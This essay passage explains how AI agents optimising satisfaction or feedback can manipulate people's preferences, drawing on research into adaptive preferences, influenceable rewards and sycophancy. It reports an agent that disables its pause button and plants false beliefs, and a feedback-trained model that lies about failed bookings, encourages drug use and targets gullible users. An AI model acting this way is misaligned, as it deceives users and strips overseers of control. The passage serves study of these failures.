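- It offers people a limited number of options, because they make more mistakes when there are too many. The best number is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. With $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, this is 19.
- It sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys. In one model with a human error rate of 10%, it asks twice.
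- It usually splits resources equally between two people, unless extra resources bring much more power to someone who already has a lot.
- It generally leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it. If it considers itself very helpful, it may disable the pause button too.
- It may give people false beliefs about each other if this helps them to cooperate.

Heitzig and Potham also ran a small simulation with one robot and one person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because the simulation included only one person, it couldn't test how the agent distributes power among people.

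Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach and for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments. They warn that faulty training could give the agent a convenient but inaccurate picture of the world, particularly of how people behave. They also aren't sure that the manipulation and the disabled buttons are faults, since the agent does these things only when they increase people's total power. That reasoning is hard to accept for a pause button, because people need the button most when the agent has misjudged how helpful it is.

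The proposal removes some reasons for coercion. The agent gains nothing from a favourable report, because it doesn't use reports, and locking the doors would normally reduce people's power. The proposal is less effective at stopping the agent from restraining one person for another's sake, because any event can be a goal, including what somebody else does at home. Suppose the agent can transfer the choice about Ben's religion from him to Ann, which halves his $X$ and doubles hers. If both start at 8, the sum of $1/X$ rises from 0.25 to about 0.31, so the agent favours leaving the choice with Ben. If Ann starts at 2 and Ben at 16, the sum falls from about 0.56 to 0.38, so the agent favours giving the choice to Ann.

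## Meeting thresholds by changing what people want

An agent can bring people up to a threshold by changing what they want, without threatening or restraining them. A patient who has given up hope of walking again may rate her care as highly as one who is learning to walk. Any satisfaction score that depends on people's wants, expectations or reports has this weakness.

### The fox and the grapes

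In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to criticise utilitarian theories that tell us to satisfy people's wants. If someone keeps the grapes from the fox, the fox loses nothing by his own standards, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he can't have them, so Elster argued that his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster called preferences that people adjust to what is possible for them *adaptive preferences*.

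Elster saw two problems for utilitarians. First, if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so utilitarianism couldn't guide our choices. Second, the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, would still have been better off with them, even though he no longer wants them.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people adapt their preferences without noticing because it hurts to want something they can't have. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to adaptive preferences for the more practical reason that people who have adapted to poverty may stop wanting things that would be good for them, which makes it harder to improve their lives.

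Some adaptation is healthy. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess isn't deceiving herself. Philosophers who defend such preferences suggest asking whether the person endorses the new preference when she thinks about it. That seems a fair test when people adapt on their own, but it is less reliable when an artificial agent has caused the change, because the agent may also have changed how she thinks about the preference.

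### Lowering expectations

Suppose a hospital agent measures a patient's satisfaction as

$$s = 5 + c - e$$

where $c$ is the quality of her conditions and $e$ is what she expects. She starts with conditions of 2 and expectations of 4, so her score is 3, and her threshold is 5. The agent can raise her conditions by 2 points at a cost of 8, perhaps by hiring a physiotherapist. It can also lower her expectations by 2 points at a cost of 1, by telling her every day how few patients recover.

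| Plan | Conditions | Expectations | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Raise conditions | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Lower expectations | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do both | 4 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

A satisficer that picks the cheapest plan that reaches the threshold lowers her expectations. A maximiser that ignores cost does both.

The threshold limits how far the agent lowers her expectations. If both agents could lower them by 20 points, the maximiser would do so, while the satisficer would stop at 2. But the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer helping her to discouraging her. It can even leave her with worse care, because once a satisficer has met the threshold by lowering her expectations, it has no further reason to improve her conditions.

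The maximiser looks better here only because it ignores cost. If it values each point of satisfaction at $v$ units of cost, it raises her conditions only when $2v>8$ and lowers her expectations whenever $2v>1$. For any $v$ between 0.5 and 4, it does exactly what the satisficer does. The problem is that changing her expectations costs less than improving her conditions, as talk usually costs less than treatment.

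The agent also has a reason to stop her expectations from rising. Suppose it has hired the physiotherapist and her score is 5. If she reads about a better hospital and her expectations rise to 5, her score falls to 4, so the agent does better if she never reads about it. This may be a more realistic danger than a campaign to lower her expectations, since the agent only has to withhold information.

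Designers could fix $e$ at 4, its value when she arrived. The agent would then gain nothing by discouraging her and would have to improve her conditions. But suppose she later learns of a treatment that could help her walk, and her expectations rise to 6. By her own standard her score is now 3, while the agent still records a 5 and counts her as satisfied because the fixed $e$ doesn't reflect what she has learned.

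### Which self should judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. In one of its examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food, so the assistant has to go against one of her instructions.

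Carroll and colleagues start from the standard model of an agent that acts and collects a reward at each step. They add the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person rates the agent's actions. The agent's actions can change $\theta$, and the same action can earn different rewards under different values of $\theta$.

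In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see any, and rates the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing is always worth zero, showing Bob conspiracy theories for $H$ steps earns a total of

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

From the third step onwards, the system does better by changing what Bob wants. No policy is best by the standards Bob holds both before and after the change, so someone has to decide which ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

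| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards the agent for making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores what all the earlier selves wanted |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in the first preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping people to develop further |
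| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but their preferences must change just as they would have without the agent | May leave the agent almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Favours clickbait and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged | Those of one self that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose that self |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

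Using people's initial ratings doesn't always remove an agent's incentive to influence their preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that goes by his initial ratings encourages him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him at it even though he is miserable.

A threshold helps Bob only if the agent can meet it without converting him. With a threshold of zero over ten steps, the agent can meet it by doing nothing, though the average rule also allows the agent to convert him. With a threshold of 500, every policy that meets it involves showing him conspiracy theories.

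ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad\text{for every } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the method picks one that the agent can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. This resembles a rule that everyone must accept an outcome, except that those who can veto it are all versions of one person.

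The hospital patient does well under this objective if cost is no obstacle. Improving her conditions raises her score from 3 to 5 when judged by expectations of 4, and from 5 to 7 when judged by expectations of 2. Both selves prefer this, so the agent improves her conditions. Bob's original self, however, objects to every conspiracy theory, so the agent can only leave him alone. Most people would want that for Bob, but the same rule would stop a teacher from introducing a bored pupil to music he would come to love.

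Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that converting Bob can seem good if we keep the numbers and change the story. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at how a preference changed, and giving weight to changes that come from careful thought about all the information. This would count the patient's new hope and discount the despair that the agent talked her into, but the agent would need a reliable way to tell the difference.

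Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every possible set of preferences and how each action changes them, so an agent that had to learn both would face a harder task. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They also suggest that letting people rate changes in their own preferences may help. A smoker could then say she wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

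### A veto for the present self

Under one proposal, a powerful AI would build a detailed model of each person and simulate that person's life in each future it could bring about. It would ask the simulated people to rate their satisfaction on a scale with a fixed minimum and maximum, then choose the future with the highest average rating over all people and times. The limited scale gives everyone equal influence, so nobody can dominate the choice by claiming enormous satisfaction.

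Critics immediately saw that such an AI could keep everyone in a protected vegetative state in which they answered every question by reporting the greatest possible happiness. The proposal's author had an answer ready. A model of each person's present self would assess whether the future self was still the same person. If not, the future self's report would count as zero.

If a future would turn someone into a person he rejects, scoring it as zero for him is weaker than giving him a real veto, because the AI still averages everyone's scores. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 10, one future gives nine people a 10 and the tenth person a zero for this reason. The average is 9. Another future gives all ten people an 8, and nobody objects. The AI picks the first future despite the tenth person's objection. If the AI instead had to meet a threshold of 7 for every person, his objection would rule out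 the first future.

Another critic argued that the veto would also block moral growth. If I can reject a future self who feels nothing but bliss because I don't want to be like that, a racist can reject a future self who has stopped being racist. The author accepted this, but thought the alternative was for designers to build their own morality into the machine and ignore the parts of people's characters that the designers disliked. The author suggested giving the simulated people access to all the AI's factual knowledge, which would at least remove racism that rests on factual mistakes, but conceded that this might be hard.

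The reply is a reasonable warning against designers who want to improve everybody else, but it understates the veto's effect. Because a rejected future self counts as zero, the AI has a reason to stop the racist from changing his mind. It might keep him away from the people and books that would have persuaded him. Carroll and colleagues' objective based on initial ratings locks people into their initial preferences for much the same reason.

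Small steps are also a problem. The patient might refuse to become someone who expects nothing, yet agree to lower their expectations very slightly every day for a year. The author later required all of a person's earlier selves to accept the later ones, which would prevent this drift but would also give a ten-year-old a permanent say over the adult she becomes.

The critic thought the question put to the present self was too confused to answer, since nobody can say what makes a later person a "valid continuation" of an earlier one. The author was willing to let each person decide that. An AI trying to get a yes could then look for futures, or descriptions of futures, that people happened to accept.

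### Language models that learn from ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns when its reward is a thumbs-up (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on ratings from simulated users in 28 scenarios. The users wanted support for a harmful habit, advice about a risky choice, help booking a ticket, or answers to questions about politics.

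The model had gone through safety training and at first behaved well in most scenarios. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft among users who gave it a thumbs-up for doing so. When a booking failed because of a technical error, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies about bookings stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of wanting the ticket, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Much as in the hospital example, the model couldn't supply what users wanted, so it tried to change what they wanted.

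A model can also learn to give harmful advice only to the users who reward it. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such advice, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent. The model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues let a model write out its reasoning after training in which 10% of users were of this kind, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

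All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some behaved unrealistically. They argue that a few exploitable users are enough to cause the problem, which is plausible for any product with millions of users.

A later experiment did involve real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions trained to earn "Love" reactions, each of which received at least a million prompts, as did the ordinary one. Users left more of these reactions when the training gave them more weight. The version trained with the most weight on them also began to end conversations for no reason. This is much less harmful than encouraging drug use, but it was still a side effect of optimizing too hard for the reaction.

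After withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This should help with flattery that users come to resent. But Carroll and colleagues show that a longer view can also increase a system's incentive to influence people. A system gains nothing by converting Bob if it looks two steps ahead, but gains a great deal if it looks ten steps ahead.

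### Satisfied users who are worse off

Sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and agreeing with them, gives people what they already want to hear, which is different from changing what they want. But Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that it can also change how people judge their own lives.

The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but in 51% of cases on average, the models said the poster wasn't. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding that, in 48% of cases, models backed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

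Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was more willing to disagree. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show how many of them went on to apologise.

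If a developer sets a threshold for user ratings so high that only the sycophantic version passes, it excludes the more honest one.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They used AI models to classify whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They counted an action as distorted if it went against the user's own values, for example if the user sent a partner a message they didn't really mean.

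Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

They also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. When the transcript showed that the distortion had happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more favourable ratings than average, but those whose actions or value judgements had been distorted gave less favourable ones, often because they regretted what they had done. Some users had sent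 messages that Claude drafted for them and then said things like "it wasn't me".

People can give a bad rating only for harm they have noticed. If a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy theory, the user feels well served, so a chatbot that only needs a good rating from him has already met its threshold. Asking users to rate the conversation again a month later would catch some regret, but not the false beliefs they still held.

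These data are limited because users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that developers use during training to predict which answers people will prefer, on 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common. That result is better than the thumbs-up ratings alone would suggest, but a preference model that protected users would have made the behaviour less common.

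### When a cap on reward would help

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In the standard method, developers train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows with its reward $r(y)$:

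$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes the model towards reward. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model originally agrees half the time. If agreeing gets a reward of 1 and correcting the user gets 0, training raises the rate of agreement to 73% when $\beta$ is 1 and to 95% when $\beta$ is 3. For a model that originally agreed only 1% of the time, the rates would be 3% and 17% at the same values of $\beta$. This training therefore has less effect on a model that already corrects the user almost every time.

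Shapira and colleagues also show that strong optimisation can favour agreement even when corrections earn a higher average reward. Suppose every correction earns 1 and agreement earns 0, except for one agreeing answer in 100, which flatters the user so well that it earns 10. Weak optimisation ($\beta = 0.1$) slightly lowers the share of answers that agree, from 50% to 48%. Strong optimisation ($\beta = 1$) raises it to 99%, almost entirely because of the flattering answers.

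A cap on the reward prevents this. If no answer can earn more than 1, the share of answers that agree falls to 27% when $\beta$ is 1. But the cap makes no difference in the simpler case, where every answer that agrees earns 1 and every correction earns 0.

Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. They calculate the smallest change that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level. Developers would need a way to recognise false beliefs, and the penalty isn't meant to remove sycophancy that the model already had.

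Models may learn most of their sycophancy before they are trained on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A cap or threshold applied only during preference training would leave in place whatever sycophancy the models had learned earlier from ordinary text and examples of good answers.

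People's preferences also seem less biased towards flattery than the usual explanation assumes. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right. The results depended heavily on whom the researchers asked and how. When users made mistaken moral claims, people in one collection favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

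Telling a model about its user had a clearer effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. An agent that looked after someone for years would have a far more detailed profile, and would need it to know what satisfied them.
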